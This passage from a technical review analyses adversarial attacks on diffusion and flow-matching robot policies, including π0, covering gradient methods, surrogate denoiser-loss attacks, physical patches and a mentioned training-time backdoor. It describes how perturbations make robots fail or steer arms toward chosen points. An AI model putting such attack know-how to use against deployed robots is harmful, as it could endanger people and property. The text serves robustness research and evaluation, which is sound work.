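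Checkpointing gives exact gradients only if the second run reproduces the first, and Kassis and colleagues found several published attacks where it did not. In one case, a widely used software library rounded the time variable differently from the checkpointing code, so the recomputed steps ran at slightly wrong times. The mismatch is tiny at each step but accumulates, and in their test with 100 steps the error was as large as the gradient. Their check requires every recomputed state to match the stored one exactly.

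Another of their cases, a defence called MimicDiffusion, is especially relevant to robots. It generates a clean image from pure noise and uses the attacked image only to guide each step, much as a diffusion policy uses its camera image. Its original evaluation left out the gradient through the guidance, which corresponds to leaving out every $B_k$, and reported 92.67% accuracy under attack. With the missing terms restored, accuracy was 25.78% by majority vote over 128 cleaned copies of each image, and 2.73% when a single misclassified copy counted as a failure. The original evaluation used one copy per image, so the tests differ, but a majority vote generally favours the defender.

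### Adjoint methods

An adjoint method avoids storing even the intermediate chunks. It treats the sampler as a differential equation and solves a second equation backwards in time to get the gradient. For flow matching, let $\lambda(\tau)$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the partly finished action at time $\tau$. It equals $\nabla_{A^0} L$ at $\tau = 1$, and

$$\frac{d\lambda}{d\tau} = -\left(\frac{\partial v_\theta}{\partial A}\right)^{\!\top}\lambda, \qquad \frac{dL}{do} = \int_0^1 \left(\frac{\partial v_\theta}{\partial o}\right)^{\!\top}\lambda \; d\tau$$

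The integral is the limit of the sum over steps as the step size goes to zero. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which introduced DiffPure, used an adjoint method for samplers that add noise throughout sampling. *AdjointDPM* (2023) derived an adjoint method for deterministic samplers, including gradients with respect to the conditioning.

The derivatives have to be evaluated along the path the sampler took, which the method recovers by running the sampler backwards. With steps of finite size, the backward run misses the original path. In the one-dimensional example, each forward step multiplies the distance to the target by 0.7. The exact reverse step would multiply it by 1.43 (1/0.7), but a simple Euler step run backwards multiplies it by 1.3. After ten steps forwards and ten back, the recovered starting point is at only 39% of its true distance from the target. The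 gradient in this example is still correct because the derivatives are the same everywhere, but a neural network's derivatives vary from point to point, so the error generally makes its gradient wrong.

Kassis and colleagues collected results for attacks on DiffPure at a budget of 8/255. Without an attack, accuracy is about 89 to 90% in every case, and lower accuracy under attack means a stronger attack.

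| How the attack computed its gradients | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Adjoint method | 70.64% |
| Checkpointing, earlier implementation | 62.11% |
| Shorter stand-in sampler | 48.28% |
| Checkpointing, Kassis and colleagues | 48.05% |

The attacks also used different numbers of PGD steps and noise draws, so the gaps are not due to gradient quality alone. *ADBM* (2024) criticises another checkpointed attack for using too few steps or too few draws. Still, DiffPure's apparent robustness fell by more than 20 points with no change to the defence.

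*Rex* (Blasingame and Liu, 2025) removes the path error with samplers that are exactly reversible by construction, including a reversible version of DDIM. These samplers retrace their path to nearly machine precision. But each differs slightly from the sampler it replaces, so its gradient is exact for a slightly different policy. Robot action chunks are small, so checkpointing the original sampler seems simpler.

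### Random noise

The fresh noise that a DDPM sampler adds at each step does not depend on the image, so it adds no term to the gradient. But both this noise and the starting noise change the intermediate actions at which the network's derivatives are computed, so each draw has its own gradient. An attacker can fix the random seed and compute the exact gradient for one draw, but the resulting perturbation may work only for that draw. The usual alternative is to average the gradients of $N$ draws, which gives a random error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$.

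In attacks on purification, Kassis and colleagues found that the averaged gradient kept getting steadier up to about 64 draws. Earlier attacks typically used 10 to 20. Attacks on policies seem to need fewer draws. Gao and colleagues used two or three fixed draws, and Yin and colleagues got no stronger patches from eight draws than from one.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that averaging gradients over draws weakens an attack, because gradients from different draws can conflict. Their attack concentrates on the draws that are easiest to exploit. Kassis and colleagues re-ran it with corrected gradients and found little benefit over plain averaging. Majority-vote accuracy was 38.28% under the selective attack and 39.45% under averaging, a difference of three images out of 256. Against a second defence, the selective attack did clearly worse. When one misclassified copy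 out of ten counted as a failure, the selective attack did better against the first defence, reducing accuracy to 10.16%, compared with 17.19% for averaging, but Kassis and colleagues attribute that gap to chance.

Averaging can miss an attack in one situation. In the earlier example with two equally good actions, a tiny change to the image leaves the action unchanged on almost every draw. The gradient on those draws is zero, so averaging them gives zero even though the change moves the average action. A real network blurs the jump between the two actions, so its gradient is not exactly zero, but most of the useful information comes from the few draws near the dividing line, where gradients are very large. This situation may be rare in practice, given the single clusters of actions that Pan and colleagues found.

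### Shorter chains and shortcuts

An attacker can also compute gradients through a shorter sampler and test the perturbation on the full one. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) used six denoising steps to attack a defence that runs 36 per round. In the one-dimensional example, a few larger steps give the same total gradient as the original ten. But a real network responds differently at different noise levels, and the shorter sampler runs it at only a few of them.

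This mismatch has weakened attacks only slightly in the measurements so far. The table shows almost no difference between the stand-in and exact gradients against DiffPure. In a harder test, with a majority vote over ten copies, the stand-in reduced accuracy to 43.75% and exact gradients reduced it to 39.45%. But the attacker must run the short sampler both forwards and backwards. Kassis and colleagues found that the original DiffHammer code instead took states from the long sampler and differentiated them as if they came from the short one. Even with steps only twice as long, the error was about as large as the gradient.

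For robot policies, gradients through a shorter DDIM sampler may produce stronger attacks than gradients through the full DDPM sampler. Chen and colleagues ran a targeted attack on the Lift task, with 50 trials per setting. The attack lowered the success rate from 100% to 52% when it used gradients through the full DDPM sampler, and to 24% when it used gradients through eight DDIM steps. They did not isolate the cause, but DDIM's gradients may be steadier because DDIM adds no fresh noise. Yin and colleagues also used DDIM gradients to create their patches against DDPM-trained policies.

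Dou and colleagues run every sampling step forwards but differentiate only one randomly chosen step, treating the action that enters it as fixed. This drops the Jacobian products and, on average, gives every step equal weight. In the one-dimensional example, the estimated gradient becomes $10 \times 0.3 = 3$ instead of 0.972. This is about three times too large, but PGD uses only the sign, which is correct. With thousands of pixels, the incorrect weights could give some pixels' gradients the wrong sign.

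They prove that the error is at most

$$\frac{\lambda\,\rho\,L}{1-\lambda}$$

where $\rho$ bounds the gradient of the loss, $L$ is the most that the sampler's updates can change per unit change in the quantity being optimised, and $\lambda$, unrelated to the adjoint variable, measures how slowly a parallel version of the sampler converges. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the bound equals $\rho L$, which is as large as the estimated gradient can ever be, so the guarantee is useful only for small $\lambda$. On image-generation tasks the shortcut cut computing costs by about 90% and often gave better results than full backpropagation. Dou and colleagues suggest that it does so by avoiding exploding gradients.

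### An objective with no gradient at the start

Even a perfectly computed gradient is useless if the objective is flat where the attack begins. With the same noise $z$ for the altered and clean images, the usual untargeted objective is

$$L(\delta) = \lVert \pi(o+\delta, z) - \pi(o, z)\rVert^2, \qquad \nabla_\delta L = 2\,G^{\top}\bigl(\pi(o+\delta, z) - \pi(o, z)\bigr)$$

where $G$ is the derivative of the final action with respect to the image. At $\delta = 0$ the two outputs are identical, so the gradient is zero however sensitive the policy is. PGD then takes the sign of zero, and the perturbation never moves. Someone who ran this attack might conclude that the policy is perfectly robust.

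Starting from a small random perturbation solves the problem. Near zero, the gradient is approximately $2\,G^{\top}G\,\delta$, which amplifies the parts of the random start that affect the action most. Different starts can change the action in opposite directions, so several are worth trying.

Using fresh noise for the altered image also makes the gradient nonzero, but its average over draws is the gradient of the variance of the policy's actions. The first PGD steps therefore push the actions to scatter more, rather than to shift together in one direction as the attacker wants. This gradient is also weak if the noise barely affects the action.

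A different objective avoids the zero gradient. Gao and colleagues faced the same problem when attacking π0's weights, and instead maximised the action's movement in one fixed direction. This broke the policy with about 100 flipped bits, whereas an objective with no preferred direction needed about 1,000. The directional objective of Yin and colleagues also needs no clean output to compare against. A targeted attack, too, has a useful gradient from the start, as long as the target is far from the clean action.

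The flat spot may partly explain why an untargeted end-to-end attack had so little effect in the Lift experiments by Chen and colleagues. Their perturbations started at exactly zero, and the attack left the success rate at 100% with DDPM gradients and 90% with DDIM gradients, while the targeted versions lowered it to 52% and 24%. However, if their reference action, the policy's output on the clean image, used separate noise, the gradient was weak at first but not zero, and 50 PGD steps should have been enough to leave the starting point. The untargeted attack may also have changed the action in ways that still let the robot lift the cube. Chen and colleagues themselves suspected the sampler's randomness, and they concluded that it is better to attack the denoiser's noise prediction than the final action.

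## Attacking the denoiser's training loss instead of the final action

Chen and colleagues introduced DP-Attacker in May 2024 and knew of no earlier attack on a robot diffusion policy. The method attacks the loss used to train the denoiser instead of the final action, so it avoids computing gradients through the sampler. This training loss is a surrogate loss, an easier objective that stands in for the one the attacker cares about.

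The attack repeats the training exercise with an altered image. It takes a good action chunk $A^*$, adds noise for a randomly chosen step $k$, and changes the pixels so that the denoiser mispredicts that noise. If $z$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\sigma_k$ is the amount added at step $k$ (leaving out a rescaling of the chunk), the untargeted attack maximises

$$L_{\text{untargeted}}(\delta) = \mathbb{E}_{k,z}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(o+\delta,\; A^* + \sigma_k z,\; k) - z\rVert^2$$

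The targeted attack starts from a bad chunk $A^{\text{bad}}$ and makes the denoiser predict *well*, by minimising

$$L_{\text{targeted}}(\delta) = \mathbb{E}_{k,z}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(o+\delta,\; A^{\text{bad}} + \sigma_k z,\; k) - z\rVert^2$$

If the denoiser correctly removes noise from the bad action chunk at every noise level, the sampler will produce that chunk, just as it would produce a demonstrated one.

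The gradient passes through only one step because the noisy chunk doesn't come from running the sampler on the altered image. The attacker makes it by adding noise to a chunk that is already known, so it does not depend on $\delta$. For the untargeted loss,

$$\nabla_\delta L = 2\,\mathbb{E}_{k,z}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta}{\partial o}\right)^{\!\top}(\epsilon_\theta - z)\right]$$

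The gradient of the training loss contains none of the Jacobian products $J_1 J_2 \cdots$ that link the denoising steps in an end-to-end attack. Each PGD step draws one $k$ and one $z$ and needs one backward pass through the denoiser and the image encoder.

### Origins in image protection

The idea comes from attempts to protect pictures from image generators. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, added faint perturbations to paintings so that a diffusion model could not imitate their style. Ideally they would have minimised the probability $p_\theta(x)$ that the model gives to the altered painting $x$, but nobody can compute that probability directly. The training loss bounds it:

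$$-\log p_\theta(x) \le L_{\text{DM}}(x)$$

They therefore maximised the training loss, estimating it at randomly drawn noise levels.

This bound is more useful to a targeted attack than to an untargeted one. Pushing the loss down for a bad chunk forces $-\log p$ down too, so the bad chunk must become likely. Pushing the loss up for a good chunk guarantees nothing, because $-\log p$ can stay low while its upper bound rises. (The noise-prediction loss weights the steps differently from the exact bound, so even the targeted guarantee is approximate.)

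*Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023) tried two other objectives on Stable Diffusion, an image generator that encodes a picture into a smaller "latent" representation and denoises that. One attack pushed the encoder's output towards that of a plain grey image. The other used gradients through the diffusion process to push the final edited image towards a target. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that the computation required by the second kind of attack led later work to concentrate on generators with a separate encoder, and that the resulting methods do not protect images against some newer models.

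Chen and colleagues had to adapt the loss because an image-editing model noises and denoises the altered picture, whereas a policy denoises an action. The attacker therefore needs a reference action chunk. For the untargeted attack, this is the same known good chunk as in the end-to-end version.

### Results on six tasks

They attacked policies that Chi and colleagues had released, rather than weaker ones trained for the experiment. They tested Push-T, Lift, Can, Square, Tool-Hang and Transport, in which two arms pass a hammer across a table. Four of the tasks have two datasets of demonstrations, one from skilled operators and one from a mixed group. Each dataset has one policy with a transformer denoiser and one with a convolutional network (CNN), for 20 policies in total. Each result is an average over 50 trials.

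The budget was 0.03, about half of Kalra and colleagues' main setting, and the per-frame attacks used 50 PGD steps per query. The target chunk set every action coordinate to 1 on the policy's normalised scale. The table gives the results for skilled demonstrations on every task except Tool-Hang, with the transformer first and the CNN second. Push-T figures are scores and the others are success rates.

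| Task | No attack | Random noise | Per-frame, targeted | Per-frame, untargeted | Universal, targeted | Universal, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.75 / 0.83 | 0.66 / 0.87 | 0.10 / 0.45 | 0.19 / 0.48 | 0.46 / 0.68 | 0.39 / 0.73 |
| Lift | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.02 / 1.00 | 0.62 / 1.00 | 0.94 / 1.00 | 0.80 / 1.00 |
| Can | 0.92 / 0.98 | 0.88 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.08 / 0.20 | 0.10 / 0.00 |
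| Square | 0.92 / 0.94 | 0.82 / 0.94 | 0.00 / 0.54 | 0.00 / 0.38 | 0.00 / 0.90 | 0.04 / 0.62 |
| Transport | 0.86 / 0.88 | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 0.66 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

On Tool-Hang, all four attacks made both policies fail every trial. Without an attack, the transformer had a success rate of 0.86 and the CNN 0.80, and random noise lowered these only to 0.82 and 0.72.

Random noise within the same budget does little damage, so the harm comes from the pattern of the perturbation. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) also reports that, on two simple surgical tasks, random noise had little effect, while optimised perturbations cut success by an average of 67% for both a diffusion policy and π0.

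The per-frame attacks reduce the transformer policies' success rate to almost zero on every task that needs precision. The exception is Lift, where the targeted attack lowers success from 1.00 to 0.02 but the untargeted one lowers it only to 0.62. The CNN policy succeeds on Lift every time under all four attacks. Lift is an easy task that probably tolerates a somewhat wrong motion. The CNN result may also mean that the attack was too weak, since Chen and colleagues report no results for that policy with a larger budget or an end-to-end attack.

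Untargeted attacks are sometimes stronger than targeted ones. They lowered success more on Square with the CNN, and a universal untargeted perturbation reduced success on Transport to zero, while the targeted one left it at 0.66. Small differences in the table mean little, because at a success rate of 0.62 the 95% margin of error for 50 trials is about 13 percentage points either way. Chen and colleagues also report two runs of the untargeted attack on Lift with identical settings, which left success at 0.66 and 0.68. Raising the attack budget to 0.05 lowered success on that task to 0.32, and cutting the budget to 0.01 left success at 1.00.

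The targeted loss can also steer the arm. On the Can task, an attack with a budget of 0.06 brought the predicted actions within about 5 cm of a chosen point. This test and a similar one on Push-T used CNN policies, so the method can work against CNNs.

Patches had much less consistent effects. Chen and colleagues optimised each patch with the untargeted loss, then rendered it in the simulator as a thin 6 cm square placed randomly on the table. For comparison, they tested patches of random noise.

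| Task | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 0.92 / 0.98 | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.44 / 0.16 |
| Lift | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.82 / 1.00 |
| Square | 0.92 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.80 | 0.34 / 0.72 |
| Tool-Hang | 0.86 / 0.80 | 0.12 / 0.56 | 0.02 / 0.48 |

The optimisation clearly matters on the Can task. On Tool-Hang, a square of random noise already lowers the transformer policy's success rate from 0.86 to 0.12, so most of that failure comes from having an unfamiliar object on the table and is weak evidence about gradient attacks.

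### The comparison with end-to-end attacks

Chen and colleagues compared the surrogate with their end-to-end attacks, which use the objective it replaces, on the same Lift policy, with the same perturbation budget and number of PGD steps. They measured the time to compute one perturbation on a single consumer GPU.

| Attack on Lift | Time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.00 |
| Random noise | – | 1.00 |
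| End-to-end, DDPM, untargeted | about 70 s | 1.00 |
| End-to-end, DDPM, targeted | about 67 s | 0.52 |
| End-to-end, 8-step DDIM, untargeted | about 6.5 s | 0.90 |
| End-to-end, 8-step DDIM, targeted | about 5.8 s | 0.24 |
| Surrogate, untargeted | about 1.8 s | 0.62 |
| Surrogate, targeted | about 1.3 s | 0.02 |

The surrogate attack is roughly 40 to 50 times faster than the end-to-end DDPM attack and also does more damage. The extra damage is surprising because the end-to-end attack optimises the robot's final action. Chen and colleagues suspect that the sampler's randomness is responsible, but they ran no experiment to check.

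The conjecture fits only some of the evidence. DDIM removes most of the randomness and improved the end-to-end attack, but the surrogate still worked better. The surrogate's own gradient is also random, because each PGD step draws a new noise level and new noise. On Push-T, where the sampler is just as random, all three targeted attacks reached the same score of 0.11. They took about 45 seconds with DDPM, 4.3 with DDIM and 1.5 with the surrogate. According to the caption, the surrogate is also more effective, but in these results it is only faster.

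A more likely reason, at least for the targeted attack, is that with the surrogate loss the perturbation is optimised over every part of the path the sampler will follow. If the attack succeeds, the sampler passes through noisy versions of the bad chunk, which are the inputs on which the attacker optimised the denoiser's prediction. An end-to-end gradient comes mostly from the last few steps, at least in a contracting sampler, and it depends on the whole path, which shifts as the perturbation changes. Nobody has tested this explanation either, and an undetected error in the end-to-end gradients, like those Kassis and colleagues found in attacks on purification, could produce the same results.

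The untargeted end-to-end attack also starts at a flat point, and the untargeted surrogate has a milder version of this problem. A perfectly trained denoiser already makes the smallest possible average error on the clean image, so the average gradient there is zero. Individual draws still have nonzero gradients, and PGD takes full-sized steps however small the gradient is, so the perturbation starts to move, but at first in a nearly random direction. The targeted surrogate has a useful direction from the start, which may partly explain why it reaches 0.02 while the untargeted one stops at 0.62.

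In image editing, Salman and colleagues found that a diffusion attack disrupted edits more than an encoder attack that needed less compute, even though a 40 GB GPU had only enough memory for gradients through a few denoising steps. They measured disruption with the Fréchet inception distance (FID) between edits of protected and unprotected pictures, which is higher the more the two sets differ. It was 168 for the diffusion attack, 131 for the encoder attack and 83 for random noise. The encoder attack used a different loss from DP-Attacker, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they do show that a surrogate doesn't always beat the real objective. Among robot policies, Yin and colleagues later got strong results with gradients through the whole sampler. The Lift comparison is therefore good evidence that the end-to-end attack it tested was weak, but it doesn't tell us much about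 end-to-end attacks in general.

### When a high denoising error does no harm

The untargeted surrogate rewards wrong noise predictions, and a wrong prediction need not produce a wrong action. Suppose the altered image shifts the action that the denoiser is heading for by an amount $m$. In the earlier example with a single correct action, the predicted noise is then off by $m/\sigma_k$, so the loss is

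$$\frac{m^2}{\sigma_k^2}$$

A shift of 1 mm gives a loss of 0.01 when the added noise is 10 mm, and a loss of 100 when the noise is 0.1 mm. Near the end of sampling, a large denoising error can therefore correspond to a movement too small to matter. The per-frame attack partly avoids this problem, because it draws one noise level at a time and PGD discards the size of the gradient. A universal attack averages over a batch before the size is discarded, so late steps could dominate. Tae and Lee, who attack the velocity predicted by π0 in a similar way, found that patches optimised against a late step alone almost never made the robot fail.

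The attacker also computes the loss only on noisy versions of one good chunk. If the altered image diverts the sampler early on, the later steps work on chunks that the attacker never tested. The denoiser may still predict well on those chunks and lead the arm to another sensible action, such as taking the other route round the block in Push-T.

Results from image models give good reason not to treat the loss as a measure of harm. In *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation*, Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023) found that they could spoil edits either by maximising the noise-prediction loss, which produced chaotic pictures, or by minimising it, which produced blurred ones.

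A pilot study for *RobustVLA*, however, offers some evidence that the loss tracks performance: the flow-matching training loss of π0 had a correlation of −0.95 with its success rate. But that study added noise to the actions, and an attacker who alters the image may raise the loss in ways that ordinary noise does not. The loss is still a reasonable objective for an attack, as the results on the harder tasks show, and Kalra and colleagues later used it to build universal perturbations against diffusion policies.

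### Is the image encoder the weak point?

Chen and colleagues argue that their attack works mainly by corrupting the encoder's features. They measured how far random noise and the targeted attack each moved the features of 1,000 training images in two CNN policies, one for Can, where the attack succeeds, and one for Lift, where it fails. On Can, the attack moved the features much further than random noise did. They conclude that successful attacks go together with a large disturbance of the encoder.

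This is only a correlation across two policies. The image reaches the denoiser only through the encoder, so any successful attack has to change the features. The experiment does not distinguish between an encoder that greatly amplifies small pixel changes and a denoiser that is too sensitive to moderate feature changes. Feature distances in two separately trained networks are also hard to compare, because each network's features have their own scale.

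The evidence is better for image generators, where Xue and colleagues ran three checks. The change in the latent representation could be ten times the change in the pixels, relative to the size of each space. Decoding the altered latent without any denoising produced much the same defects as the full edit. When they ran PGD on the latent itself, with a budget nearly ten times the pixel budget, the denoiser still predicted the noise reasonably well.

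Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, then attacked diffusion models that work directly on pixels and have no such encoder. At a budget of 16/255, the noise-prediction attack raised the FID (higher is worse) of edits by Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 44 to 225, but that of edits by a pixel-based model only from 109 to 110. End-to-end attacks also failed on the pixel-based models, and Xue and Chen concluded that the denoiser itself is robust. But Shih, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Is Not a Barrier*, attacked pixel-based models successfully with a loss aimed at the denoiser's internal features, so part of the apparent robustness came from the choice of loss.

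Even if image denoisers were robust, the result would not carry over to robot policies. Xue and Chen attribute the robustness to training the denoiser on images with every level of Gaussian noise added. A policy's denoiser is instead trained on noisy actions. The image features enter as conditioning, and standard training adds no noise to them, so there is no similar reason to expect the denoiser to tolerate altered features.

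The results on the six tasks also suggest that the encoder is not the whole explanation. The transformer and CNN versions have different denoisers, and the targeted attack leaves one at 0.02 on Lift and the other at 1.00. This evidence is not conclusive, because the versions were trained separately and their encoders also differ. Running PGD directly on a policy's features, as Xue and colleagues did with latents, would separate the encoder's effect from the denoiser's, but Chen and colleagues report no such test.

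## Which denoising steps an attack needs to reach

DP-Attacker covers the whole denoising process by drawing a new noise level at each PGD step. Later attacks target only part of it, but not the same part. In February 2025, Kalra and colleagues attacked a diffusion policy only in its late steps, arguing that early actions are too random to be worth attacking. In August 2026, Tae and Lee found that attacking the first step is enough against π0 and π0.5, and that attacking the last few is nearly useless. These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because Kalra and colleagues' attack may have covered most of the steps.

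### The late-step attack

Kalra and colleagues described this attack in the first version of their paper. The attack computes a new perturbation for every camera image, using 40 PGD steps and a budget of 0.0625, against a DDPM policy with 100 denoising steps. It lowered the success rate on Lift from 1.00 to 0.25 and the score on Push-T from 0.88 to 0.23. Kalra and colleagues reported an 80% saving from skipping the early steps.

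The 80% saving doesn't match the condition in the printed algorithm. A comment describes an attack on the last $K - T_{\text{attack}}$ steps, which is 20 steps with $K = 100$ and $T_{\text{attack}} = 80$ and fits the 80% saving. But the condition is $k < 80$, and $k$ counts down from 100 at the noise end, so the attack would cover the 79 steps from 79 to 1 and save only 21%. The experiments may have used either version.

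For an attack on the final action, either version could work. Suppose each of 100 steps closes 3.5% of the remaining gap to the target, so that together they remove about as much noise as the ten steps in the earlier example. The last 79 steps then supply 97% of the gradient, and the last 20 supply 52%. Both partial gradients have the correct sign, so leaving out the early steps does little harm. This is because later steps overwrite most of what the early ones did, not because the early actions are random.

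Some independent evidence suggests that the earliest steps of a diffusion policy matter little. *Two-Steps Diffusion Policy for Robotic Manipulation via Genetic Denoising* (2025) proposes starting the denoising slightly later, because Gaussian noise already covers the range of the noised actions and the skipped step is "uninformative". The work by Salman and colleagues that inspired the late-step attack is weaker support, because they limited their gradients to a few steps to save memory, not because they had found those steps more important. *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (2023) reports that they used four steps.

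The late-step attack succeeded, so attacking the late steps was sufficient, but this does not show that the early steps would have been a poor target. The later version of the paper replaces this attack with one that uses the denoiser's training loss.

### Measuring the change in velocity

Tae and Lee attack the velocity that a flow-matching policy predicts at a chosen step. They number π0's ten steps from $k=0$ at the noise end to $k=9$, and maximise

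$$L_k(\delta) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\,\bigl\lVert v_\theta(A^{\tau_k}_{\text{adv}},\, o^{+}) - v_\theta(A^{\tau_k}_{\text{clean}},\, o)\bigr\rVert^2, \qquad \tau_k = k/10$$

Here $o$ is the clean observation, $o^+$ is the same observation with the patch, and the two chunks are the partly denoised actions the sampler produces with and without the patch. This is a surrogate loss like DP-Attacker's, but it doesn't require a known good chunk.

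At $k=0$ both chunks are the same pure noise, so the attacker doesn't have to run the sampler. At $k=5$, the attacker first has to run five steps, and the gradient also passes back through them.

The first step is also a more sensible target than the argument about randomness suggests. Pure noise $z$ contains no information about the action, so a perfectly trained network can only predict the average action for the image, minus the noise: $v(z,o) = \mathbb{E}[A\mid o] - z$. When the attacker compares two such velocities, the noise cancels:

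$$L_0 = \bigl\lVert \mathbb{E}[A\mid o^{+}] - \mathbb{E}[A\mid o] \bigr\rVert^2$$

Attacking the first step therefore amounts to shifting the average action, much like attacking a policy that predicts its action directly.

The choice of step affects only the patch's design. At run time the patch appears in the wrist camera's image, so it affects the conditioning at all ten steps.

Tae and Lee optimised each patch for 500 PGD steps on 696 wrist-camera frames from LIBERO-Spatial, then tested it unchanged on all four suites, with 100 trials per suite. They repeated this with three random seeds. The patches started as uniform grey squares, which avoids the zero gradient an untargeted attack has when it starts with no perturbation.

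### Early steps work, and adding more makes the attack worse

Patches optimised against any one of the first six denoising steps made π0 fail on essentially every task it could otherwise solve, while those optimised against any one of the last four almost never did. Several early steps worked equally well, so Tae and Lee chose the first, which needs the least computation.

They expected a loss summed over several early steps to be at least as strong, but it was weaker.

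| Steps included in the loss | Spatial | Goal | Object | Long | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| First three | 73.8% | 59.4% | 90.3% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| First five | 72.3% | 67.0% | 95.3% | 84.1% | 79.7% |

The multi-step results vary a lot between seeds. On Goal, the standard deviation is 27.7 percentage points with three steps, compared with 0.5 for the one-step attack. A supplementary table also gives attack success rates of 92% for three steps and 77% for five, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The decline is much clearer with all ten steps in the loss, where the success rate was 14.9%.

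The robot tended to fail in the same way, by closing its gripper long before it reached anything, although closing the gripper is a normal part of the task. In five episodes that Tae and Lee examined, the patched policy closed the gripper within the first seven control steps, whereas the clean policy waited until about step 46. The patched policy then moved the arm 40.6 cm on average with the gripper closed, and the arm's closest approach to the object averaged 18.6 cm.

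### Conflicting gradients

Tae and Lee attribute the decline to conflict between the steps' gradients. The gradient of a summed loss is the sum of each step's gradient $g_k$, and these can point in different directions. The cosine similarity between the first and last steps' gradients was about −0.35, on a scale from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions). Pixel changes that increase the attack's effect at the first step therefore tend to reduce it at the last.

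They measured the overall cancellation as

$$R = \frac{\lVert \sum_k g_k \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert g_k \rVert}$$

The ratio of the summed gradient's length to the total length of the individual gradients is 1.00 for a single denoising step and falls to 0.45 for all ten, so more than half of the combined length cancels. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component, so a shorter gradient doesn't weaken the attack by itself. Conflict between the steps' gradients matters when it reverses the direction in which a pixel should move.

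To test this explanation, they used PCGrad, a method from multi-task learning that removes the conflicting parts of gradients. It raised the attack success rate from 92% to 100% with three steps, from 77% to 100% with five, and from 14.9% to 30.9% with ten.

That is good evidence that conflict plays a part, but conflict doesn't seem to explain everything. With three steps, $R$ is still 0.94, which is very little cancellation for a drop of 8 to 22 percentage points. With ten steps, PCGrad raised $R$ from 0.45 to 0.74, but the attack still failed on most tasks. The late steps were poor targets even on their own, so including them probably dilutes the loss as well as creating conflict.

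### Whether an early error grows

Tae and Lee attribute the strength of attacks on early steps to errors that build up during sampling. They gave the sampler the patched image at one step and the clean image at all the others, then tracked how far the velocity differed from a clean run. When the patched image was used at an early step, the difference first shrank and then grew about threefold, even though every later step used the clean image. The patch's immediate effect was largest at steps 2 and 3, but the difference it caused there did not grow more strongly afterwards.

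A growing velocity difference may come from the sampler correcting an earlier error rather than from a growing error in the action. Suppose an image allows exactly one action $a$, so the ideal velocity is $(a - A^\tau)/(1-\tau)$. If a patch changes the first velocity by $m$, the action chunk is off by $0.1m$ after that step. Each of the nine remaining velocities then differs from its value in the clean run by about $-0.11m$, and together these differences cancel the error exactly, so the final action is still $a$.

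In this ideal case the velocity difference drops after the first step and then stays constant. In π0 it grows threefold instead, which could mean either a growing error or a stronger correction. Gao and colleagues found that π0 greatly shrinks small random differences in its starting noise, so errors in most directions probably don't grow much overall.

A simpler explanation for the first-step patch's success is that the patch stays in the image throughout denoising, and a patch that shifts the average action at the first step probably shifts it at later steps too. If so, the attack doesn't need an early error to grow. Running the robot with the patched image at only the first denoising step would test this directly, but Tae and Lee's injection experiment tracked velocity, not task success.

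The idea that early errors grow came from *FlowHijack* (April 2026), in which An, Luo and colleagues trained a backdoor into π0. Their attack needs a wide window of early steps. Its success rate was 23.9% when the corrupted training covered the first 10% of the path from noise to action, 57.4% for the first 20% and 100% for the first 40%.

### The weaker attacks

π0 had appeared robust in an earlier benchmark, and Tae and Lee argue that this was because previous attacks ignored the denoising process. They compared DRIFT with a random patch and two existing methods, EDPA and UADA. EDPA disrupts the image features and their alignment with the instruction, while UADA maximises the squared distance between the final action chunks produced with and without the patch. In the table, "action change" is the average change as a share of the largest possible change.

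| Patch | π0: attack success | π0: action change | π0.5: attack success | π0.5: action change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.7% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 2.7% |
| UADA | 13.2% | 4.3% | 30.5% | 3.9% |
| EDPA | 25.3% | 5.4% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| DRIFT | 99.8% | 8.5% | 99.3% | 20.0% |

The patches on π0 were 32 × 32 pixels, except for EDPA's, which had to be 64 × 64 to have any effect. All patches on π0.5 were 64 × 64.

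EDPA disturbs the encoder's features without using the sampler. It did no better than a random patch on π0.5, which suggests that an attacker has to disturb those features in a way that the action generator responds to.

In this comparison, however, UADA was an end-to-end attack, since Tae and Lee computed its gradients through all ten sampling steps, according to the supplement. UADA is designed to change the final action, but DRIFT's patches changed it about twice as much on π0 and five times as much on π0.5. As in the Lift experiments by Chen and colleagues, the end-to-end attack seems to have failed because of poor optimisation, possibly caused by gradient conflict.

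UADA's results also varied widely between seeds. On LIBERO-Spatial with π0.5, its attack success rate over three seeds averaged 34.7%, with a standard deviation of 46.2 percentage points. Those figures would fit one patch that made every task fail and two that had almost no effect. An attacker who made several patches and kept the best would have done far better than the average, so 30.5% understates what this attack can do.

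Yin and colleagues showed that end-to-end gradients can produce strong patches, both when the patch covers a quarter of the image and when it is much smaller. On Push-T, a patch covering 2.8% of the image, close to the 2% that DRIFT covers on π0, still moved the action in the intended direction on 79% of observations. Their loss rewards movement in one fixed direction, which may reduce the conflict between denoising steps, but nobody seems to have measured this.

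### A threshold in the budget, and weak transfer

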